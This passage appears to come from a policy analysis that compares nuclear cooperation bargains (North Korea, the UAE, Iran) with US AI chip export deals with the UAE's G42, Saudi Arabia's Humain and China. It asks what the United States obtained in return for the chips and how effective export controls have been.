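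North Korea therefore gave up little that it could not recover. The consortium delivered oil, which North Korea burned, and started a reactor project that the consortium could halt. Both sides could back out, as the model in the previous section suggests they should be able to when states have little trust in each other. The *Agreed Framework* also refers to a letter of assurance in which President Bill Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, but if the consortium failed, any American replacement would need the approval of Congress.

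Delivery was slow. Congress disliked the deal and was reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the cost of the reactors. KEDO did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, when the reactors should have been nearly finished.

The freeze held for about eight years. In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to running a secret enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments within weeks. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and said it had reprocessed the roughly 8,000 fuel rods the deal had left in storage. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

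Critics of the deal can point out that North Korea probably began its enrichment work while it was receiving oil, so the payments did not end its nuclear ambitions. Defenders can point out that it made no new plutonium at the frozen site for eight years and never completed two larger reactors that would have produced far more than its small one. The deal froze specific plutonium facilities and covered enrichment only indirectly, through an earlier declaration by the two Koreas. North Korea could therefore comply with the freeze, which inspectors monitored, while working on enrichment, which they did not.

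### The UAE and the "gold standard"

The United Arab Emirates had neither enrichment nor reprocessing when it negotiated for American cooperation, and it promised to acquire neither. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009), the agreement took effect on 17 December 2009. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009), one speaker stressed that the renunciation was "not merely a pledge", because Article 7 of the agreement prohibits both activities. The United States would also export no nuclear technology until the UAE brought into force the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors wider access. If the UAE broke its promise, the United States could cancel the agreement, as World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* notes. (The "123" is the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs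 such agreements.)

Days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium, rather than an American company, to build four reactors at Barakah. The last of them entered commercial operation in 2024. American consent still mattered because the Korean design relied on American technology. The UAE has kept its commitments under the agreement.

The UAE is the clearest success of the four, and probably the easiest. It had no enrichment plant to close and no scientists who would lose their work, and it could buy fuel on the world market. It gave up little by renouncing an option it had not begun to use, and it gained quick access to expensive technology and a reputation as a responsible buyer.

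The UAE also protected itself against a later buyer getting a better deal. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If a neighbour obtained better terms, the UAE could ask to reopen its own.

That clause became important on 22 July 2026, when the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that leaves open a path to enrichment. The two governments will first study whether enrichment makes sense, including its effect on proliferation. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, finds the terms more restrictive than press leaks had suggested. Saudi Arabia may not enrich beyond 5% without American consent, and the United States has an effective veto over its nuclear projects. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement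 for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) is much more critical. It notes that the deal could permit enrichment of up to 20% and does not require the Additional Protocol, and that the substitute inspections appear to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Both could be right about the text, since Nephew mostly compares the deal with the leaks and the Association mostly compares it with the UAE's terms.

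*Trump in Trouble* (Hacohen and Nachtigal, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, reports that the UAE soon invoked its clause and demanded the same terms. If so, the United States put at risk a commitment that the UAE had kept for 16 years. The day after the Saudi deal was signed, President Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel. That question was still unsettled when the agreement went to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review.

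### Iran and a change of president

The 2015 deal with Iran differed from the others because Iran mostly got relief from heavy sanctions. Iran had already built thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift the sanctions related to its nuclear programme in exchange for limits on the programme and inspections.

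Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its older centrifuges. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, and both steps were hard to undo. But it put its surplus centrifuges into storage, where it could get them back.

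The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Most of the sanctions relief came in January 2016, but many foreign banks remained wary of doing business in Iran because other American sanctions were still in force. Miller (2019), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, recommended making relief "prompt and meaningful" in such bargains, with export credits and clearer rules on permitted business.

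President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire, and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

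If Iran cheated on the nuclear deal, a single participant could force the return of United Nations sanctions. Iran's only recourse against American withdrawal was to stop complying itself. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave it without a vote. A contributor to an ISSF discussion of Miller's work took the withdrawal as evidence of how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

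In November 2026, after six months of war between the United States and Iran, Lovering described Trump as insisting that any peace deal ban Iranian enrichment, although Washington had just left open the possibility of Saudi enrichment. Al-Monitor's *Saudi nuclear deal adds new wrinkle if Iran talks resume* (2026) suggests that this contrast could strengthen Tehran's position in any new talks. Any future American offer to Iran also has to overcome the memory of the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018.

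### Does civilian help make weapons more likely?

Four prominent cases cannot show whether nuclear cooperation usually restrains its recipients, and statistical research has produced conflicting answers.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. Fuhrmann argues that trained people and working facilities make a weapons programme cheaper to start, and that governments will find the option more tempting if they later face a serious threat.

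Suppliers may also have cared less about restraint than the official bargain suggests. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mainly used them to strengthen useful political relationships, and found very little support for the view that norms and nonproliferation explained them. A supplier that wants to please an ally will probably hesitate to punish it for breaking its commitments.

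Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, challenged Fuhrmann's 2009 article, and he replied. Such studies are difficult partly because a state already considering a weapon has an extra reason to seek civilian help, so its interest in a weapon may come before the assistance. Few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a handful of them can also change a statistical result. In his own research, Kroenig pointed to a narrower danger, namely help with enrichment, reprocessing or the weapon itself.

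In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, which is nearly the opposite of Fuhrmann's conclusion. Such programmes attract monitoring that can detect weapons work, and they give a government more to lose if suppliers impose sanctions.

His earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), explains why the effect is easy to miss. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions a credible threat to states seeking the bomb. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. The states that depended most on the United States had the most to lose and tended never to start, so those that went ahead were mostly the ones that American sanctions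 could hurt least. Drezner described the same selection effect, which hides successes, for sanctions in general.

Fuhrmann and Miller may disagree less than it seems. Technical help makes a bomb easier to build, but dependence on the supplier gives the recipient more to lose by trying. Which effect is stronger should depend on whether the supplier would really punish a recipient, and many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied predate the American laws. In Miller's account, recipients hold back because they fear losing the relationship, so supplying reactors without a credible threat would do very little to restrain them.

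### What carries over to chips

The clearest parallel between reactors and chips is that the United States can control its technology inside another country's product. The UAE needed American consent even though it bought its reactors from South Korea, and a chip made in Taiwan likewise remains under American jurisdiction. The United States may be in a stronger position with the best AI chips than it was with reactors. In 1975 it needed France and Canada to close off South Korea's alternatives, whereas the leading chip designers are American. That advantage will shrink if Chinese chips improve.

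Recipients will also compare their terms. South Korea resented that Japan was treated better, and the UAE, which later bargained for chips too, got a clause in its nuclear agreement tying its terms to those offered to others. A chip supplier that relaxes its conditions for one buyer should expect others to ask for the same, whether or not they have such a clause.

Suppliers of reactors and chips have different kinds of leverage after delivery. A power reactor can run for 60 years but typically needs fresh fuel every one to two years, so an owner that cannot enrich uranium has to keep returning to a supplier. A chip needs only electricity, so its owner can keep running it without the seller's consent, but it becomes outdated within a few years and the owner will want a replacement. Chip suppliers therefore have frequent chances to renegotiate, but they have nothing like fuel to withhold from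 chips already installed.

Inspection is much harder to transfer to compute deals. IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, and a state that wants plutonium has to get it from fuel that inspectors can account for. Inspectors could in principle count chips, but two data centres with identical hardware can be doing very different work, and a computation leaves no material behind to weigh. Even in the nuclear case, inspection did not always satisfy the supplier. When a South Korean official offered to open the French plant to American inspectors, the Americans replied that the problem was having a plutonium facility in the country at all.

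Nuclear negotiators also agree that they ultimately want to prevent a bomb, and they can define the steps towards one in physical terms. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched above 5%. Negotiators have still argued for decades about whether the treaty permits those steps. A chip supplier can write a fairly precise rule about who may own or use the hardware, so security conditions are the nearest equivalent of nuclear safeguards. A promise not to build dangerous AI, however, has no agreed threshold comparable to an enrichment level, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a harmful one.

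## What have the Gulf states given in return for chips?

The fullest record of a bargain over AI chips comes from the United Arab Emirates, and most of it concerns G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a promise from G42 is close to a promise from the state. American officials first wanted the company to break with its Chinese suppliers. They later sought investment in the United States and a way to see who was using the chips. G42 is now considering a sale to American owners.

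| When | What the United States wanted | What the UAE gave or promised | What the UAE got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to April 2024 | A break with Chinese suppliers | G42 removed Huawei equipment and moved its computing to Microsoft | $1.5 billion from Microsoft, but slow chip licences |
| May 2025 | Investment, and protection for American technology | Large investments in the US, and audits of its own data centres | A framework for a 5-gigawatt campus |
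| November 2025 | Progress on the investments, plus security and reporting | More investment, and a compliance system inside G42 | Approval for up to 35,000 GB300-class chips |
| February 2026 | Proof that barred users could not reach the chips | A plan for live monitoring of G42's clusters | Nothing immediate |
| July 2026 | On the official account, support in the war with Iran | That support, renewed investment pledges and, reportedly, a plan to make G42 American | A favoured export category, and licence-free chips for some buyers |
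| September 2026 | American ownership of G42 | Exploratory talks | Nothing yet |

### Leaving Huawei

G42 built its infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and by late 2023 American officials were trying to untangle those ties. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, officials had also considered adding G42 to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. G42 therefore faced the threat of blacklisting as well as the offer of chips.

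G42, an Emirati national champion, made concessions before it had secured a supply of chips. It removed its Huawei equipment and moved its computing onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Export licences bind only companies, so the promises had to be written into another agreement. Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments, the first of its kind, backed the deal, which also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Much of the work of checking on G42 therefore fell to a private American company.

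CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the Biden administration supported the investment while continuing to tighten chip controls. G42 got money and a powerful partner, but the chips came slowly, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put the UAE in a tier of countries with a cap on chip imports.

The removal of Huawei equipment is probably the clearest success among the Emirati concessions. Replacing working hardware costs money, and G42 had no obvious reason to do it except American pressure. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its China ties.

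The main doubt is whether those ties left Abu Dhabi. The Senate Democrats cite reports that G42 moved its Chinese investments to a new firm, and a Bloomberg headline from July 2024 identifies the recipient as Lunate, which is also in Abu Dhabi. If that is right, Abu Dhabi kept the investments that G42 gave up. It is also impossible to say how much G42 acted to get chips and how much out of fear of the Entity List.

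### Investment in the United States

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule on the eve of the president's Gulf tour in May 2025. During the visit the two governments agreed on an "AI Acceleration Partnership". In *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the US Commerce Department described a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt, and a joint working group to be set up within 30 days. (The group held its first interagency meeting ten months later.)

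The department's announcement did not specify the number of chips. Press reports of a preliminary agreement put it at up to 500,000 a year, including 100,000 for G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, the full campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of deliveries at the reported maximum.

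In return for chips, the UAE promised to protect them and to invest in the United States. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, listed regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments as protections, and compared the arrangement to the UAE's civil nuclear programme, with its strict safeguards. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and under the May framework it would match its data centres at home with investment in American ones.

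Just Security reports that the Commerce Department authorised chip sales only after pressing the UAE to make the investments it had pledged. The first licences, issued in October 2025, went to American companies operating in the UAE. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes G42 insisting that it, too, could safely own the most advanced chips.

Without an agreed baseline, nobody can say how much of the UAE's investment the chips produced. The pledge works out at $140 billion a year, from a country whose economy produced a little over $500 billion in 2024, so the UAE is either making an extraordinary effort or counting generously. Its trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule. But the Commerce Department puts existing Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and Emirati funds had strong commercial reasons to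 buy into American AI companies anyway. I suspect the matching requirement changed where and when some of the money went, and that much of the rest would have come regardless.

A fund gives up little by investing in an American data centre, because it owns a share of the data centre afterwards. G42, by contrast, gained only a better reputation in Washington by discarding its Huawei equipment.

### The same approval for G42 and Humain

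On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to two Gulf companies in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's government-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not spell out. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the sales, recommended publishing the requirements. Until they are published, outsiders can't check whether either company has complied.

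The approvals covered far fewer chips than the companies wanted. G42 got about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 chips earlier on the day of the approvals.

Deliveries have been smaller still. Before the July 2026 rule change, only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached G42. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first shipments would bring online 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing on the campus with OpenAI and other American partners. By Just Security's ratio, 200 megawatts would need about 70,000 chips, twice what the November approval allowed G42 to buy, so much of the hardware would have to arrive under other permissions.

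Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that in October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, in phases starting in the last quarter of the year. The planned processors would fit within the 2025 approval and are less than 5% of the 600,000 that Humain once advertised.

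Just Security sees signs of weakening demand in the region for the most advanced chips, which may help explain the gap along with licensing. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applying existing models over training new ones, and the UAE's minister for AI spoke of a measured expansion rather than building "blindly". If demand is weakening, a supplier that judges its leverage by a recipient's press releases will overestimate it.

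### Watching who uses the chips

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan for a system that would let American officials see how its chips were being used. The company connected the plan to Pax Silica, the State Department's programme for securing AI supply chains with partner countries. Helberg praised the plan at the hearing a day later. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg told members G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", using cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, which could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to the company's clusters.

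Those involved have described the system's progress differently. G42 announced its "intent" to develop it. According to the State Department's account of the working group's 26 March meeting, reproduced by UAE Preferred, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. An undated UAE Embassy page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes it as a pilot that tracks every workload in real time. These descriptions don't establish whether an American official can yet look into a G42 cluster and identify its users.

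The State Department described G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as already operational and as a gold standard that both governments accept. The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to define the standards that govern its own purchases. That is a fair concern about any compliance system designed by the company it is meant to constrain, although the audits and government oversight that Al Otaiba promised would address much of it if they happen.

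The monitoring plan passes only part of the test of success. G42's promise to let a foreign government watch its customers is good evidence of leverage, because G42 would have had little reason to make it without the prospect of chips. It is much less clear whether G42 has kept that promise. Helberg described the plan as voluntary, and the rule that gave G42 licence-free chips five months later does not mention it.

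### Data centres under fire

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies. Just Security reports that Iran aimed some of its earliest drone and missile strikes at data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's cloud servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. That month a ceasefire collapsed and missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened the Stargate campus in a video.

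Observers had speculated that the Gulf states were buying American technology partly to tie the United States to their defence. But the data centres did not deter Iran, and some became targets.

The war also made the Gulf a worse place to put chips. Two of the Just Security contributors had modelled the economics of data centres. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. In their model, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital costs a year were together enough to push expected returns in the UAE below those in the United States. The delay and added costs are assumptions, and satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus has continued. But speed was the Gulf's chief attraction for American companies, and a delay of a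 few months would remove that advantage.

The war had the opposite effect on the UAE's political position. At the March meeting, American officials called their commitments to supply chips "ironclad", provided that the UAE could show it was complying with security requirements. By early summer, infighting in Washington was still holding up the exports, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated.

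### Licence-free chips until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and D:3, the group for chemical and biological concerns, and into A:5 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). A:5 is a favoured group that includes India, South Korea and many European states.

An advanced chip bound for the UAE still needs a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). The article disputes much of the press coverage, which described the result as licence-free trade. The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but excludes state-owned companies and government contractors. It also names eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and two Emirati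 ones, G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

Under the published rule, the authorisation for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after it began, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. A sale to Americans is therefore the most obvious way for G42 to keep its access, but not the only one. The authorisation for the government agencies on the list has no expiry date.

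The change also removed some of the supplier's controls. The Commerce Department had attached its security conditions, including limits on remote access from China, to individual licences. According to Just Security, those conditions no longer apply where no licence is required. BIS kept its general rules on prohibited uses and users, and the November 2026 rule on remote access probably closes part of the gap. But for nine months, G42's best reason to keep its monitoring promises is its wish for a renewal.

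### Who will own G42?

The July understanding apparently included American ownership of G42. UAE officials had indicated that G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from early September that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars. TNW relayed a further report that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new vehicle in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks. As of early December 2026, no sale appears to have been announced.

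Selling a majority of G42 to American owners would be a larger change than it sounds, because the stakes that Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already hold were not enough to secure permanent access to chips. The effect of a sale would depend on its terms. American owners with real control would bring G42 under American law in a way that is hard to reverse. But passive American funds might own most of the shares and leave Sheikh Tahnoon running the company, and the rule does not explain which of these arrangements would count.

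Nvidia's troubles have complicated the timetable. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal relationships with Gulf leaders, stepped down in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals would survive because they are based on agreements between governments.

### Why did the United States upgrade the UAE?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the official reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury (the American name for the campaign against Iran), and its commitment to match investments. Only the support for the campaign was new, because the UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and was reaffirming earlier investment promises.

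Other evidence also points to the war as the reason for the rule. Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years, but after the fighting began they approached the White House directly and cited India's improved trade status after it became a major defence partner in 2016. The rule also reaches far beyond AI. It eases exports of military goods, commercial satellites and oil and gas equipment, and it lifts restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes, which would have been unnecessary in a bargain about data centres.

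Saudi Arabia is a rough comparison for the UAE. In November 2025 the Saudi company Humain got the same allowance as the Emirati company G42, although G42 had spent two years meeting American demands and Humain was about six months old. In July 2026 the UAE, which Just Security calls a close and vocal supporter in the war, moved into the favoured group, and Saudi Arabia did not. Two countries that differ in many other ways can't settle the question, but the approvals follow wartime alignment more closely than concessions on technology.

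If the war is the main explanation for the July 2026 upgrade, the upgrade is weak evidence that chips work as an inducement. The UAE had its own reasons to help because Iran was attacking it, and there is no public sign that Washington offered better access beforehand in exchange. The upgrade looks like a reward for help the UAE had already given, which may encourage other partners even if it did not change the UAE's behaviour.

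Critics suspect that payments to President Trump's family business played a part. The Senate Democrats write that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. Peng Xiao later joined World Liberty's board. Their report lists ten policy decisions after the deal that favoured the UAE and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. In February 2026 House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate.

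The White House denies any conflict of interest. When Democrats raised the stake at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, arguing that the administration wants to export AI chips. No investigation has found improper conduct.

The timing neither proves nor disproves the allegation. The $500 million stake came ten months before G42's first approval, which covered only a third of what G42 wanted. Saudi Arabia got the same approval on the same day without being part of the World Liberty deal. These facts weaken the case for a direct exchange, but a financial tie could have made officials more receptive in general without determining any particular decision, and comparing dates would not detect that. If the stake did matter, the inducement ran the other way, with the UAE paying to change American policy, and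 some of the influence attributed to compute would be due to Emirati money.

### Did Washington get enough?

Just Security concludes that the administration gave away control over compute while asking for remarkably little. Apart from the plan for G42's ownership, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in July and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

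There is little public evidence of how chips have affected the Gulf states' relations with China and Russia. Helberg said that when American officials raise concerns about particular transactions with China, the UAE works to address them, and that such concerns arise with most partners, including Canada. Outsiders can't measure this case-by-case cooperation. At the March working group, Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology while "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". The Washington Institute had recommended using chip exports as leverage to limit recipients' ties with China. There is no public sign that Washington demanded general limits on ties with either China or Russia, so it would be wrong to say that chips failed to secure them. Washington seems to have used much of its leverage for other things.

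American officials can reply that the UAE gave up Huawei, accepted audits and promised monitoring before July, and that these earlier concessions should count too. That is reasonable for G42 but less persuasive for the government agencies, which now have licence-free access with no expiry date, and for the conditions on earlier licences, which Washington gave up without getting anything obvious in exchange. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, defends the upgrade as good for AI security. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that he dismissed some of the commentary on it as "inaccurate".

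The Middle East Institute defends the wider strategy, describing the contest with China as a "compute marathon" in which the side with the most computing power leads, and arguing that the United States should add capacity through partners abroad. By contrast, Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, as warning that the change worsens an already severe chip shortage and slows American AI development.

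The disagreement is about whether chips or electricity is scarcer. If American companies have more chips than they can power, a data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to total computing capacity. If chips are scarce, each one that goes to G42 is one fewer for American companies, and the matching investments do little to help, since a new data centre in Texas needs chips too. The effect also depends on who owns the chips. Those that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi still belong to an American company, although they are within range of Iranian missiles. Those that G42 owns add to American strength only as long as G42 stays on the American side, and the UAE has carefully avoided promising to do so itself.

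## Why did China hold back from chips it was allowed to buy?

The Gulf states asked for more chips than Washington would license, but in 2026 China would not let in all the chips Washington had licensed for it. By early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Eleven days later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

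Beijing seems to have held back mainly because it wanted Chinese chipmakers to have the home market and did not trust Washington to keep selling. The licences were also a poor inducement because Washington never publicly asked the Chinese government to do anything in return for the H200.

### What the controls were for

BIS justified the October 2022 controls by pointing to China's use of advanced chips for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips. The controls were therefore not an attempt to bargain, and the fair test is whether they slowed China's AI industry.

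Chinese companies found several ways round the American chip controls. The easiest was to legally buy the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia designed to fit under the limits, beginning with the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 was the basis for the R1 model that shook American technology shares in January 2025. R1 was mostly evidence of a large gap in the first version of the controls, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Many people instead took it as proof that the controls had failed.

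Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Other companies used chips abroad instead of importing them. In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so their company could train a model on rented Nvidia servers there. The remote access rule of November 2026 targets this kind of rental. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips through a gap in the rules. At a House hearing in July 2026, the Republican Bill Huizenga attacked BIS for guidance that, as he read it, let the companies keep them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, replied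 that companies without a licence should report themselves, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

China's longer-term answer was to make its own chips. Beijing had been subsidising the industry since at least 2014, before the controls, but the controls brought it customers, since a Chinese internet company that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three quarters of the H200's. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has to work without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and American controls on high-bandwidth memory limit how many finished chips Huawei can assemble. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about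 600,000 of the 910C in 2026.

### How much did the controls slow China?

US export controls reduced the amount of compute in China. The research group Epoch AI surveyed the world's AI supercomputers in 2025 and found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies have reason to hide their clusters, so the true gap may be smaller.

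Prices in China also point to a shortage. AsiaOne quotes a person familiar with the market as saying sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules still bar, cost more than 20 million yuan.

The controls' effect on models is smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls, and Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began. The best evidence that chips were part of the cause comes from the developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's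 report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less compute in training.

A company short of chips has a reason to blame the shortage, but DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting a weakness in its own product. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers by months at the frontier and had a considerably larger effect on how widely they could deploy their models, but they did not keep China out of the competition.

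By late 2026, American policy was no longer the only cause of the shortage. The price of an H200 server tripled over a year, even though Washington went from refusing H200 sales to licensing them in that time.

### The H20: sold, banned, allowed and unwanted

Nvidia learned on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

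The administration relented in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was not even America's third-best chip. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage purchases.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. In August officials urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to pause production. In September the regulator told the biggest internet companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

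By then the United States allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, but there were almost no buyers. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the large orders it had hoped for never arrived, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Those sales were less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). (Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar.) The American government's 15% share of H20 sales would have been worth about $690 million in a quarter like the one before the ban, but only $7.5 million on sales of $50 million.

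### The H200: a better chip and a slower answer

On 8 December 2025, a little over a month after meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200's total processing performance is more than six times the H20's. Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively" and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds.

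The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington collects its share as a 25% tariff when Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States, before they are shipped to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that this route infuriated those who wanted to keep Chinese laboratories short of compute.

In mid-January 2026, the same week BIS changed its review standard, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country, Reuters reported. Kessler still pushed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters put the limit at 75,000 chips per company, but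 Nvidia had delivered none by then.

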